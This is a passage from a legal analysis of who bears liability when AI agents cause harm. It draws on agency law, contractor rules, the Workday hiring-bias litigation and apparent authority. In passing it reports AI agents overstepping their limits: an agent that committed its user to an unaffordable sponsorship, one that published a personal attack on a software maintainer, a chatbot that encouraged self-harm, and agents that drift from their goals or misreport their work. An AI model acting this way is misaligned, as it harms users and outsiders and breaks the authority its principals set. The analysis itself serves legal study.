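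When control is divided, Lior asks who was best able to monitor, supervise and guide the system in that case. In one example, a security robot runs over a small child in a shopping centre's car park. If the centre owns the robot, chooses its route and can watch it remotely, the centre is the likely principal. If the designer knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software, both the designer and the centre may be principals, and the child's family could claim the full amount from either. This test is flexible, but a deployer may not find out whether it was the principal until after an accident.

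Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, objects to the employee model for a different reason. Employees can go against the company's plans, whereas an AI system carries out a design that the company chose, so calling it a rogue employee hides the company's role. Brady would treat the system as part of the company. The objection is persuasive for firms that build their own closed systems, which are Brady's main concern, but weaker for the small shop, which designed nothing and may be as surprised as its customers by what the system does.

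### When does an AI agent go on a frolic?

Lior thinks an AI system can never act outside the scope of its employment because, unlike a human employee, it has no private life and exists only to serve its principal. The likelier danger is what Lior calls excessive loyalty, where the system takes bizarre or extreme steps to complete its task. Lior cites a researcher's account in which most humanoid robots that were supposed to touch their left ear with their right hand tried to reach it through their head.

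If purpose decides the scope of employment, Lior's conclusion follows easily, because the software has no private purpose. The law professor David Vladeck draws nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Huberman, Vladeck warns that the agency relationship may break down when a machine chooses a course of action that its programming did not specify in advance. That would exempt much of what AI agents do, since they are designed to choose their own course of action.

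Huberman prefers the approach in *Bushey* and *Bazley*, under which the deployer should be liable for harm that is a characteristic risk of giving the machine its particular task, even if nobody authorised or wanted the behaviour. Driving errors are a characteristic risk of using a self-driving car. But if the car experiments with saving energy, starts its engine in a closed garage to charge the battery, and kills someone with carbon monoxide, Huberman thinks the harm may fall outside the scope of employment.

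*Acting with AI* would release users from responsibility in more cases. It treats "autonomous drift", in which an AI agent replaces its goal or changes course without checking with anyone, as a computational frolic. The user would no longer be responsible, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design because it built a system that could drift without a mandatory check. The "user" is whoever gives the instructions, so for an AI agent in a company's back office, the user would be the deployer.

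The paper gives courts four questions to answer from the AI agent's logs:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of steps connect that goal to the harmful act?
- Was the act within the AI agent's declared abilities and permissions?
- Did the AI agent take a high-risk step, such as one that affects outsiders or cannot be undone, without asking for confirmation?

An AI agent can exceed its authority without drifting from its task. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, which he could not pay. *Acting with AI* does not call this a frolic, because the sponsorship was a means of getting him to Davos. Its examples of drift include a companion chatbot that begins encouraging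 self-harm although nothing the user asked for led to it.

Another incident from early 2026 is harder to classify. A volunteer software maintainer rejected a code contribution from an AI agent, which then wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent's operator had reportedly let it fix bugs, respond to other developers and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post. Under Lior's approach, the attack could not fall outside the scope of employment. Huberman's test would probably lead to the same result, because a harmful post is an obvious risk of letting software write about its dealings with people and publish without review.

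*Acting with AI* divides the incident into stages. The operator authorised the general activity, and the AI agent moved towards drift when it wrote the attack. The attack's publication without review raises the question of whether the system should have required confirmation. The operator's liability depends on how much freedom it knowingly gave the agent and whether it ignored warning signs.

The comparison with a frolic has an important weakness. The bakery is not liable for the weekend trip because the driver took it for personal ends, and the victim can still sue the driver. An AI agent that drifts has no ends of its own in that sense, and the victim cannot sue it. *Acting with AI* suggests holding the developer liable instead, but Herbosch explains that US product liability does not cover purely economic loss and usually judges a faulty design by whether it was reasonable. A customer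 who lost money through drift could therefore have no claim against the business or the developer.

Huberman's test looks better suited to deployers because its result depends on the task and the permissions, which they decide. *Acting with AI* does offer a useful rule of evidence, that missing or selective logs should count against whichever company controlled the logging. It also notes that a California statute, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, including a deployer, from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

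### How far ordinary negligence goes

Herbosch doubts that tort law needs to treat an AI agent as a substitute employee. Many scholars argue that AI is too unpredictable for negligence, which covers only foreseeable harm. He replies that the category of harm must be foreseeable, not the exact event. A deployer can predict that an AI agent may pay an invoice to the wrong account, even without knowing which invoice. The court then treats relying on the AI agent like any other risk and asks whether taking it was reasonable.

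US courts sometimes judge negligence with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose that reviewing an AI agent's larger payments would cost a company $20,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $500,000 loss to an outsider from 10% to 2%. The review would prevent an expected loss of $40,000 a year (8% of $500,000), so a company that skipped it would be negligent under this formula.

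The standard is also stricter the more the deployer knows. If the AI agent is simple and the developer has explained its limits well, Herbosch would judge the deployer almost as strictly as if no proof of fault were needed. He would be slightly more lenient with people who oversee repetitive work, because human attention fades and frequent warnings make people less alert. An employee who must approve three hundred routine actions a day will probably stop reading them, so a deployer would do better to require approval only for the few that could cause serious harm.

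His argument about foreseeability depended on systems being built for specific tasks, and he expected it to weaken as AI agents could do more kinds of work. General-purpose AI agents with access to email, files and payments have made that concern more pressing. Deployers can reduce the problem by limiting what an AI agent can access, for example by blocking it from sending money so that it can't pay the wrong person.

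Negligence law still leaves gaps in liability. US law imposes a general duty to take care where there is a risk of physical harm, but it imposes no general duty on AI deployers as such, and it sometimes limits claims for purely economic loss. Many mistakes that office AI agents can make, such as errors in orders and account records, cost people money without injuring anyone. In the UK taskforce's view, users' liability also depends on carelessness.

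Claimants must also prove that better supervision would probably have prevented the harm. To help them, Herbosch suggests shifting the burden of proof, as the EU once proposed, or including good logging in the deployer's duty of care. He would place strict liability mainly on developers, and not on deployers.

In the burst-pipe case, the shopkeeper would have a strong negligence claim if the AI agent had already turned off the heating on an earlier cold night and the manager had done nothing about it. Under Huberman's version of employer liability, the manager would have to pay even for a first failure that sensible testing had not revealed, if a reasonable caretaker would have left the heating on.

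## Is the independent contractor the software, or the vendor that supplies it?

Suppose the property manager in the burst-pipe example had hired a heating firm instead of using an AI agent, and the firm's engineer had carelessly left the system off during the frost. Under the usual rule for independent contractors, the shopkeeper next door would claim compensation from the heating firm. The manager would have to pay only if it had been careless itself or if one of a few exceptions applied.

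The heating firm decides how to do the job, so it can prevent the mistake more easily than the manager. It runs its own business and can build the cost of accidents and insurance into its prices. It also has assets from which the shopkeeper could collect damages.

US courts did not always follow this rule. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, explains that some nineteenth-century courts held whoever paid for the work liable, even if an independent carpenter or mechanic had done it. By the twentieth century, courts generally held the client liable only if it controlled the work or had the right to control it.

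The reasons for the contractor rule do not hold for software, which has no business, insurance or money, whereas the vendor is usually a company that has all three. If a court treated the manager's AI agent as an independent contractor, the shopkeeper could not sue it, and the manager could use the rule to avoid paying.

### Ten factors, applied to the software and to the vendor

The best-known US list of factors for telling employees from independent contractors is in § 220(2) of the 1958 Restatement, and Lior applied it to AI systems. The list names ten factors and allows others, and no single factor is decisive.

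| Factor | The AI agent | The vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the details of the work | Employee: the deployer writes instructions and sets permissions | Contractor: the vendor directs its own staff and designs its own product |
| A distinct business | Employee: it has none | Contractor: it sells to many customers |
| Whether specialists usually do such work unsupervised | Varies: firms supervise call-centre staff closely and outside lawyers hardly at all | Contractor: few customers supervise a software company |
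| Skill | Varies with the task | Contractor: building an AI agent takes specialist skill |
| Who supplies the tools and workplace | Mixed: often the vendor's servers, but the deployer's records and accounts | Mostly contractor: it uses its own equipment |
| Length of the engagement | Employee, if it runs for years | Unclear: a subscription can also last for years |
| Payment by time or by job | Does not apply | Varies: a monthly subscription or a fee per task |
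| Whether the work is part of the client's regular business | Employee, if it serves the deployer's customers | Employee, if its product does so |
| What both sides believe | Does not apply | Contractor: the contract usually says so |
| Whether the client is in business | Employee: the deployer is | Employee: the deployer is |

Under the multi-factor test, the software is closer to an employee, as Lior also found, and the vendor is closer to an independent contractor. Van Loo objects that so many factors can obscure the important one, the client's ability to monitor and punish whoever does the work.

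Some vendors are not contractors. A company that delivers a finished program and leaves the customer to run it resembles the seller of a crane, and the rules on defective products and careless design fit it better than the rules on contractors. A company that hosts the AI agent, updates it every week and handles the cases the agent cannot solve resembles an outside call centre. Many vendors fall between these two.

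### When the client still has to pay

The contractor rule has four main exceptions. Each would give a deployer different things to do.

A client is itself at fault if it chooses a contractor carelessly. Under US law, it must take reasonable care to find a competent one if the work could injure people when done badly. A deployer would therefore have to test the AI agent, describe the job accurately to the vendor, and ask how the product has performed elsewhere. This exception concerns the choice of contractor, so it requires little daily monitoring. But a deployer that renews its subscription after a string of failures is making a new choice with more information.

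A client that keeps control over part of the work must use that control carefully. The Institute's commentary on this exception (§ 414 of its 1965 Restatement on torts) says that a general right to stop the work, inspect it or receive reports is not enough, and that the client must keep some control over how the contractor does the job. A deployer that only reads a weekly report and can switch the AI agent off would therefore probably fall outside the exception. One that writes the standing instructions and sets the refund limits would probably fall within it, and would have to write those instructions with care, check whether the AI agent follows them, and change them when they fail. However, the exception as the Institute states it covers physical harm, so it would seldom help a customer who has only lost money.

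The third exception is for inherently dangerous work, such as demolition. The client is liable if the contractor fails to take the precautions that the danger calls for, even if the client chose the contractor carefully. The danger has to come from the task, so an AI agent that often makes mistakes does not turn invoicing into dangerous work. The exception would cover an AI agent that controls the mixing of explosive chemicals. Its deployer would need to specify the precautions in advance, have someone watch the process as it runs, and keep a way to stop the process that does not depend on the AI agent.

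The last exception is the non-delegable duty, as in the case of the homeowner's sewer trench. Supervision is not a defence, so courts do not need to decide how much is enough. The deployer has to decide which checks would save it more in compensation than they cost. It would also have to check the results rather than rely on the vendor's assurance that everything is working, which would not protect it.

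English law has a similar rule and similar exceptions. In a 2020 case, the UK Supreme Court held that Barclays Bank was not vicariously liable for a self-employed doctor who had allegedly assaulted job applicants at medical examinations the bank required, because he was in business on his own account. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the court held that a school authority could owe a non-delegable duty to a pupil who suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson run by a contractor. The pupil was a child in the school's care and had no say in who taught her. A customer who receives a wrong bill from a shop's AI agent has a much weaker claim to such a duty.

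In the United States, many disputes depend on whether a statute creates a non-delegable duty. Van Loo describes how courts from the 1970s onwards interpreted the Fair Housing Act as creating one, so that property owners were liable for discrimination by the people they used. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court took a narrower view. A sales agent had allegedly refused to sell a house to a mixed-race couple, and the couple sued the owner of the real estate company. The court held that ordinary tort principles apply where the Act does not mention a non-delegable duty. That left the couple with claims against the sales agent and the company, which was in financial trouble.

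Regulators have since imposed such duties more directly. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has told banks to develop policies for monitoring outside call centres and debt collectors, and the Federal Trade Commission has ordered Facebook to monitor app developers and punish violations. A bank that replaced its outside call centre with a vendor's AI agent would have trouble arguing that it no longer had to monitor the calls.

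### How far firms answer for those they outsource to

Van Loo uses these developments to argue that the contractor rule protects large firms less than most lawyers think. Courts look for a firm's power to "police" the contractor, which Van Loo divides into monitoring, giving instructions and punishing. Technology has made the first two much cheaper. Henry Ford walked his factory floor with a stopwatch, whereas a bank today can listen to any call its outside call centre makes. Amazon tracks its delivery contractors' routes through an app, and its dispatchers can phone a driver who is running late.

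Some judges have recognized that technology can give companies more control over the people who work for them. Taxi companies often escaped liability for their drivers because they had little control over them. But in several cases in which passengers alleged assaults by Uber drivers, courts sided with the passengers on the issue of control, citing the company's constant contact with drivers by smartphone, its limits on drivers refusing rides and its use of passenger ratings. For more than a century, US courts held that shipowners were not liable for negligent doctors on board. A federal appeals court abandoned that rule in 2014, partly because cruise lines could now supervise medical care from shore by video and other remote links.

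Van Loo's examples show a trend more than a settled rule. Many are early rulings that only allowed a claim to continue. The claims against Uber could still fail because an assault falls outside the scope of employment. Van Loo also draws on copyright cases, such as the one against the music-sharing service Napster, but copyright law has its own version of vicarious liability.

The trend still matters to deployers. A business that can read a log of everything its AI agent does, and change its instructions at any time, has far more power to police the work than a taxi company had, so a clause calling the vendor an independent contractor may not protect it. The business might even be tempted to check the logs less often, the kind of effect Jennifer Arlen and Bentley MacLeod criticise in the law on contractors.

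### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading US case on a vendor's liability involves Workday, which sells human resources software by subscription. Employers put its platform on their own websites, where it collects job applications and helps to screen them. The software does less than many AI agents, but employers use it for work that their own staff would otherwise do.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. He said one job's requirements matched the contract work he was already doing for Hewlett Packard. He applied for another job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

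Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. He first argued that Workday was an "employment agency", which federal discrimination law covers. The court dismissed that complaint in January 2024 but let him file a new one, according to the law firm Proskauer. In the new complaint, he also argued that Workday was the employers' agent.

In July 2024, US District Judge Rita Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, accepted this argument as a legal basis for the claim. The federal statutes on race, age and disability discrimination at work all define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor is such an agent if employers have delegated to it a function they traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. The vendor's use of software made no difference, because earlier courts had looked at which function the employer delegated,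 not at how the delegate carried it out.

One of those earlier cases involved a company that ran retirement benefits for employers and allegedly used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. An appeals court held that the company could be liable as the employers' agent. Lin reasoned that, under Workday's argument, the company could have avoided liability by selling employers an automated system that made the same calculation.

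Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly supplies a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it have no idea. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the rejections before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that the vendor had to be liable, because otherwise it appeared that nobody would be.

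The agent in this ruling is Workday, the company. Lin did not hold that software can be a legal agent. Her test also differs from the common law's, which requires a legal agent to act under the principal's control. She allowed a claim against Workday partly because nobody had alleged that its customers tightly controlled it or its tools. In an accident case, the absence of tight control would help to show that Workday was an independent contractor. Kleinberger's advice to ask whether someone is an agent "for the purposes of" a particular consequence explains how Workday could be both.

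The ruling gives applicants an additional defendant without releasing the employers. Lin wrote that employers cannot escape liability for discrimination by delegating hiring to someone else. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quotes a lawyer who interprets the position of the federal agency that enforces these laws the same way. On that reading, employers are responsible for their vendors' mistakes and should vet the tools, even those advertised as free of bias.

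### The employer's criteria and the vendor's decisions

A vendor does not become an agent merely because an employer uses its product to discriminate. Lin gave the example of an employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty. The spreadsheet company is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider whose service delivers the rejections is not an agent either. The complaint alleges that Workday's software took part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others, rather than just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

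Workday disputes that description. It told the court that it does not recommend applicants or screen them out, and that customers can switch its AI features on or off. One such feature compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the argument for now. The court reasoned that the software may still participate in the decision even if it cannot reject anyone without some action by the employer.

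The distinction is clear at the extremes. If a warehouse tells the software to reject anyone without a forklift licence, the warehouse has set the criterion and the software has only applied it. If the software ranks applicants by preferences it learned from the warehouse's past hiring, the vendor's product has helped to make the decision. But many businesses instruct AI agents in ordinary language. If the warehouse asks for people with "a steady work record", the AI agent might mark down an applicant who took a year off for cancer treatment. A court could reasonably hold both the warehouse and the vendor responsible, because the warehouse chose the wording and the vendor's product interpreted it.

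Whether or not the vendor is the independent contractor, an employer that screens applicants with an AI agent should ask for skills the job needs and avoid vague preferences. It should also compare how often the agent rejects older and younger applicants, and have a person review the rejected applications when the rates differ without good reason. If the employer cannot find the cause, it can switch the screening feature off.

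### What the courts have decided by December 2026

In her 2024 ruling, Lin dismissed Mobley's employment agency theory for good, because he had found the vacancies himself and Workday had not recruited him. She also dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination. His main remaining theory was disparate impact, meaning that a selection method disproportionately disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

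In May 2025 the court allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other people can join. It covered applicants aged forty or over who had applied through the platform since September 24, 2020 and had not received a recommendation. The decision was preliminary, and its only direct effect was to have potential members notified of the case. The group could be very large. Sellers reports that, according to court filings, employers had used Workday's software to reject about 1.1 billion applications. People had until March 7, 2026 to join, according to a notice carried by the radio station KCCR.

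Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have taken that view, but Lin rejected it, the trade publication HR Dive reports. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately, according to Law360's timeline of *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

According to the same timeline, a court ruled on June 1, 2026 that Workday does not have to hand over its bias-testing data because attorney-client privilege covers it. Applicants may therefore have to prove bias without the vendor's own tests. Employers may also have trouble getting those tests, since a vendor that shares privileged material with customers risks losing the privilege.

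On June 22, 2026, Lin allowed claims against Workday under California's discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this law makes Workday directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. The law can apply even when the applicant and the job are outside California, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Lin also let one plaintiff pursue a claim that the software uses signs such as medical leave to screen out people with health problems. She struck out two additions the plaintiffs had made without permission, a claim of bias against Asian Americans and a theory based on how Workday hires its own staff.

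No court has found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far only allow the plaintiffs to try to prove it, and the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, has not yet ruled on the agent theory in this case. Workday calls the allegations false. In a statement in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), it said its technology looks only at qualifications and does not make hiring decisions.

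On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the collective action, which more than 15,000 people had joined by then (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). The hearing is due on March 9, 2027. If Workday succeeds, each person would have to sue separately, and few are likely to think one lost job application worth the cost.

### Contracts between vendor and deployer

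If both the vendor and the deployer may be liable, their contract often determines which of them finally bears the loss. It may contain an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses from certain claims. It may also cap what the vendor has to pay, often at one year's fees.

Suppose a shop pays a vendor $24,000 a year for an AI agent, under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at that amount. The AI agent sends a customer's financial records to a stranger, and the customer wins $300,000 from the shop. The shop can recover at most $24,000 from the vendor, so it bears at least $276,000 itself. With an uncapped indemnity, it could recover the full $300,000, provided the vendor could afford to pay. A vendor may also insist that the shop indemnify it against any claim that results from the shop's own instructions.

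Courts sometimes refuse to let a business pass on the whole cost of breaking the law. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), an apartment developer settled claims that its buildings broke federal rules on access for disabled people, and then tried to recover the cost from its architect. A federal appeals court rejected the attempt because a developer that could shift all its liability by contract would have less reason to comply. A court could raise the same objection if an employer sought full indemnity from a vendor for discriminatory hiring.

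Other clauses matter more than the indemnity for day-to-day oversight. A deployer can ask for complete logs, advance notice of changes to the underlying model, permission to run its own tests, and a deadline for fixing serious faults. A small business that accepts the vendor's standard terms may get none of these.

The customer whose records went astray never signed the contract, so it does not bind her. She can claim the full $300,000 from the shop, and if she can show that the vendor was careless too, the $24,000 cap does not limit her claim against the vendor. But she generally cannot enforce the vendor's promises to the shop. If the shop goes out of business before it pays her, even an unlimited indemnity may not help her, and she would have to prove her own case against the vendor.

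## Does the commercial agent fit software that sells and buys?

A commercial agent's main job is to bring about contracts for someone else, unlike a heating firm, which repairs its client's boiler and normally makes no contracts in the client's name. Manufacturers use commercial agents to find buyers and agree terms where they have no staff. Some businesses now give similar work to AI agents, which quote prices to customers or order stock from suppliers.

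The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive* (1986) on self-employed commercial agents, 86/653/EEC, defines a commercial agent as a self-employed intermediary with continuing authority to negotiate sales or purchases of goods for a principal, whether or not the agent may also conclude them in the principal's name. This definition excludes salaried shop assistants, who are not self-employed, and people who sell only insurance, who do not deal in goods. The Directive also excludes unpaid agents and those who trade on commodity exchanges.

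An AI agent may have continuing permission to sell shoes, but it is not self-employed and nobody pays it. Its vendor could fit the commercial agent category better. Suppose a software company runs a selling agent for a shoe manufacturer all year, negotiates with shops through it, and keeps 5% of each sale. The company would closely resemble a traditional commercial agent that has automated its own work, and a court might treat it as one.

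### Which of the Directive's rules suit software

A commercial agent must act in good faith and look after the principal's interests. It must make proper efforts to negotiate the deals it is told to pursue, pass on the necessary information it has, and follow reasonable instructions. The principal must also act in good faith. It must give the agent documents about the goods and the information the agent needs, and say within a reasonable time whether it has accepted, refused or failed to carry out a deal. It must also warn the agent if it expects much less business than usual. The two sides cannot contract out of these duties.

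Most of the principal's duties are also good instructions for a deployer. The duty to supply documents becomes a duty to keep the AI agent's data current, because an AI agent with an old price list will quote old prices. The duty to tell the agent about refused orders becomes a duty to record when the warehouse refuses one, since the AI agent may otherwise promise the same shoes to the next shop. The commercial agent's duty to pass on information becomes a list of events that the software must report to a person, such as a large buyer's threat to leave.

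The Directive does not require the principal to monitor the commercial agent. It relies on the agent's good faith, which makes sense for someone with a reputation and an income to protect. A deployer that copied this arrangement would send instructions, wait for reports and otherwise leave the software alone. That is too little supervision for an AI agent that can misreport its own work.

The rules that protect the commercial agent's income, which cover commission, notice and a payment when the relationship ends, serve no purpose for software itself. Notice is at least one month in the first year, two in the second and three from the third. Member states must also provide either compensation or an indemnity for the customers the agent brought in, and the indemnity cannot exceed one year's average pay. These rules could still matter to the shoe manufacturer if the software company counts as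 a commercial agent. If that company has earned €60,000 a year, the manufacturer might have to give three months' notice and pay an indemnity of up to €60,000 to end the contract after three years.

A commercial agent loses its commission if the sale falls through and the principal is not to blame. A similar rule is worth including in contracts with vendors. If a shop pays its vendor only for orders that customers keep, the vendor has a reason to stop the AI agent from overselling, which it would not have if it were paid for every conversation.

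The duty of good faith is hardest to replicate in software when the vendor has its own interests. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that configures a shopping agent, through instructions the user never sees, to favour retailers that share revenue with it. A human commercial agent who secretly did this would breach the duty. The software owes no duty, but Stern and Greenwood write in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a company running a purchasing agent for customers may be their legal agent under US law and owe them loyalty. The company may try to avoid this by structuring the relationship as an independent contractor's. Rather than rely on that label, a business that buys through such software can check for favouritism by comparing a sample of its purchases with other sellers' prices.

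### When a deal binds the business

The Directive governs only the relationship between the commercial agent and the principal. National law determines when a deal binds the principal to the other side. Under § 164 of LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, a declaration that an agent makes in the principal's name and within the agent's authority takes effect directly for and against the principal.

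In the United States, the American Law Institute bases actual authority on what the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Software has no beliefs, so a court applying this test to an AI agent would have to ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions and permissions would have understood. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit suggests that a deployer's commands and settings could show express authority. Implied authority might arise if the deployer has repeatedly let the AI agent do the same kind of task.

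Suppose a café chain tells its AI agent to keep the cafés supplied with paper cups. The agent also orders lids, which are arguably incidental to the task, and then napkins, which are not. If the chain pays for napkins every month without objecting, it will have trouble arguing later that they were outside the agent's authority. A deployer that wants to keep its agent's authority narrow therefore has to monitor the software and object early.

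#### Spending caps

Suppose the chain has told the AI agent not to spend more than €2,000 on an order, but the agent orders €9,000 worth of cups. The order exceeds the agent's actual authority. But if the supplier didn't know about the cap, and the chain had given the software a company account and paid for several large orders before, the supplier can argue that the software appeared to have authority. Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026), a law firm's guide to Australian law, explains that internal limits are irrelevant unless the principal communicates them to third parties.

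The chain could not avoid the problem by having the AI agent order without naming the chain as the buyer. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an undisclosed principal cannot rely on secret instructions that give its legal agent less authority than the seller would reasonably have assumed.

A technical cap works differently. If the ordering system cannot send an order above €2,000, no contract above that amount is formed. Desai and Riedl argue that software controls of this general kind may be stronger than the law's ways of disciplining a human agent. However, a limit on the payment card may stop the payment only after the chain owes the money. A cap on single orders also does not stop five orders of €1,900, so the chain needs a daily limit as well.

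#### Published limits and withdrawal

Outsiders can learn some of the limits on a commercial agent's power in advance from German commercial law. Under the *German Commercial Code*, in Trans-Lex's English translation, commercial agents with authority to conclude business cannot change existing agreements, for example by giving a customer longer to pay, and can accept payments only if the principal has specifically empowered them. Other limits affect an outsider only if the outsider knew or should have known of them.

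No comparable list exists for AI agents, so a business has to publish its own. A shop might state beside the chat window that its AI agent can give discounts of up to 10% and that staff must confirm anything larger. Customers should see this before they rely on an offer, since Air Canada was still liable for its chatbot's error even though another page on its website was correct. The law firm Baker McKenzie adds that authority may depend on the permissions and credentials a company gave the AI agent, as well as how it presented the agent to others. The shop also has to follow its own notice, because if it regularly honours 30% discounts, customers may reasonably believe that the limit no longer applies.

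Withdrawing authority requires notice too. Under the American Law Institute's rules, apparent authority can outlast actual authority, as it did when Arthur charged Paul's account at the lumber yard. A café chain that replaces its purchasing agent should therefore cancel the old agent's credentials and tell the suppliers. Otherwise a forgotten copy of the old agent might keep placing orders that the chain has to pay for.

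A business can be liable for deals it never authorised anyone to make. Suppose a reseller's AI agent falsely claims to sell for a manufacturer, and the manufacturer learns that customers are paying deposits because they believe the claim. The manufacturer must take reasonable steps to tell them that the agent does not act for it. If it does nothing, it may be liable to customers who then lose money.

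#### Prompt repudiation

If an AI agent exceeds both its actual and apparent authority, the business can reject the deal or ratify it. Silence can count as ratification, so a business that wants to reject the deal should do so as soon as it finds out, and should not keep the goods or the money.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a business whose chatbot gave a customer a discount code it had no authority to offer. The ordering system rejected the code, so the customer paid a deposit on a large order and wrote the code in the comments. The owner refunded the deposit, cancelled the order and explained that the code was invalid.

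The owner's quick response made it hard to argue that the business had ratified the discount. But if the chatbot had apparent authority, that response would not have helped, because the business would already have been bound and the cancellation could have been a breach of contract. The rejected code is relevant to apparent authority because it gave the customer a reason to doubt the offer before paying.

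A business can get a safer right to cancel by writing one into its contracts. IMDA's working group imagines a company whose AI agents buy goods and whose staff review the purchases weekly. The company could negotiate a right to reverse any purchase within that week. The supplier would then bear part of the cost of the company's slow supervision. A large buyer could probably impose this term on a small supplier more easily than a small buyer could impose it on a large one.

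### Do customers see a separate agent?

The American Law Institute's definition of apparent authority covers "an agent or other actor", so a third party does not have to prove that an agency relationship existed. Mik reports that DeMott believes the doctrine could provide "anchor points for liability" when a business presents a "non-person tool" to third parties as able to act for it. The business should not be able to defeat customers' claims by proving that it never told the software to make the offer at issue.

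Mik suspects that the doctrine of apparent authority is redundant for a tool, and also doubts that its conditions are met. The doctrine depends on a third party's belief that one entity may act for another, but a customer on Amazon's website may not distinguish between Amazon and its shopping bot. If the customer sees only Amazon, there is no separate agent whose authority could be apparent. The doctrine would be even harder to apply to software that works in the background, or to two AI agents that deal with each other.

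Mik's objection is convincing for a shop's own website, and customers lose little if a court accepts it, because the court can treat the offer as the shop's own statement. DeMott's approach is more useful when software arrives from outside. If a cup supplier receives an order from a purchasing agent that claims to buy for the café chain, the supplier can easily see the software and the chain as separate. Even if the supplier regards the software as a tool, it still doesn't know whose tool it is. The supplier can trace its belief that the software is buying for the chain to something the chain did if the order came through an account the chain had opened for the AI agent, but not if a stranger's software merely typed in the chain's name.

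### What the business is taken to know

Agency law also treats principals as knowing some of what their legal agents know, which is called imputed knowledge. Under § 5.03 of the Restatement, a principal has notice of a fact that the legal agent knows or has reason to know, if the fact is material to the legal agent's duties. The American Law Institute reports that a US appeals court applied the rule in a case against Tamko, a maker of roof shingles. The homeowners' roofers had opened packages that carried Tamko's purchase terms, and the court treated the homeowners as knowing what the roofers knew.

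For deployers, the rule would matter most for messages and logs that no employee reads. Suppose a customer tells a shop's AI agent on Monday that the plug of a new heater has melted. The AI agent refunds the price and closes the case. On Thursday it sells the same model to another customer, whose heater starts a fire. If a human clerk whose job included handling complaints had read Monday's message, the law would treat the shop as knowing of the danger on Thursday. The rule does not strictly apply to the AI agent, which is not a legal agent, but a court that extended it by analogy would reach the same result, and the shop could not defend itself by showing that no employee had opened the log.

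A related rule in German law, in the translation published by Trans-Lex, treats human commercial agents as authorised to accept notice that goods are defective, so a customer who complains to the agent has complained to the principal. This rule would suit AI agents well, because a business that tells customers to take complaints to its software should not be able to deny receiving them.

According to Mik, DeMott thinks imputed knowledge could "simplify litigation" and reduce the legal effects of the software's opacity. Mik urges caution because a deployer might be taken to know everything its AI agent had processed or could have inferred. Mik adds that the doctrine deals with knowledge in human brains, while information in a neural network's weights is hard to extract.

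Part of this difficulty would disappear if the rule covered only records the AI agent handled during its task. The heater complaint is a message an employee could have read, unlike what the model learned in training. The requirement that the fact be material to the agent's duties would narrow the rule further. A complaint about a plug might not count if the customer sent it to software that only books delivery times.

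The adverse interest exception to imputation would rarely help deployers. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) explains that the law does not impute to a principal knowledge that a legal agent acquires through conduct entirely adverse to that principal. An AI agent has no private interests to pursue against its deployer, though a deployer might invoke the exception if an attacker had taken control of the software.

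The shop would have good reason to search incoming messages for words such as "smoke" or "burn" with a separate filter, send the matches to an employee, and stop selling a product while that employee investigates. The rule would not require the shop to read every message, which nobody could do for a busy AI agent.

### Contracts that no person sees

Legislatures and courts have already dealt with contracts made by software, mostly without treating the software as a legal agent. The US federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a record without an individual's review at the time. Baker McKenzie considers the definition broad enough for modern AI agents.

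According to the statutory text on Justia, a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the law attributes the program's actions to the person the contract would bind. The Act removes one objection to automated contracts but leaves attribution to other law, so it does not settle whether the café chain owes €9,000 for the cups.

In a 2007 English case, insurers set criteria in a program that brokers used to obtain quotes and issue policies. The High Court held that policies issued through the program could bind an insurer that did not yet know about them, because the insurer had invited brokers to make contracts that way.

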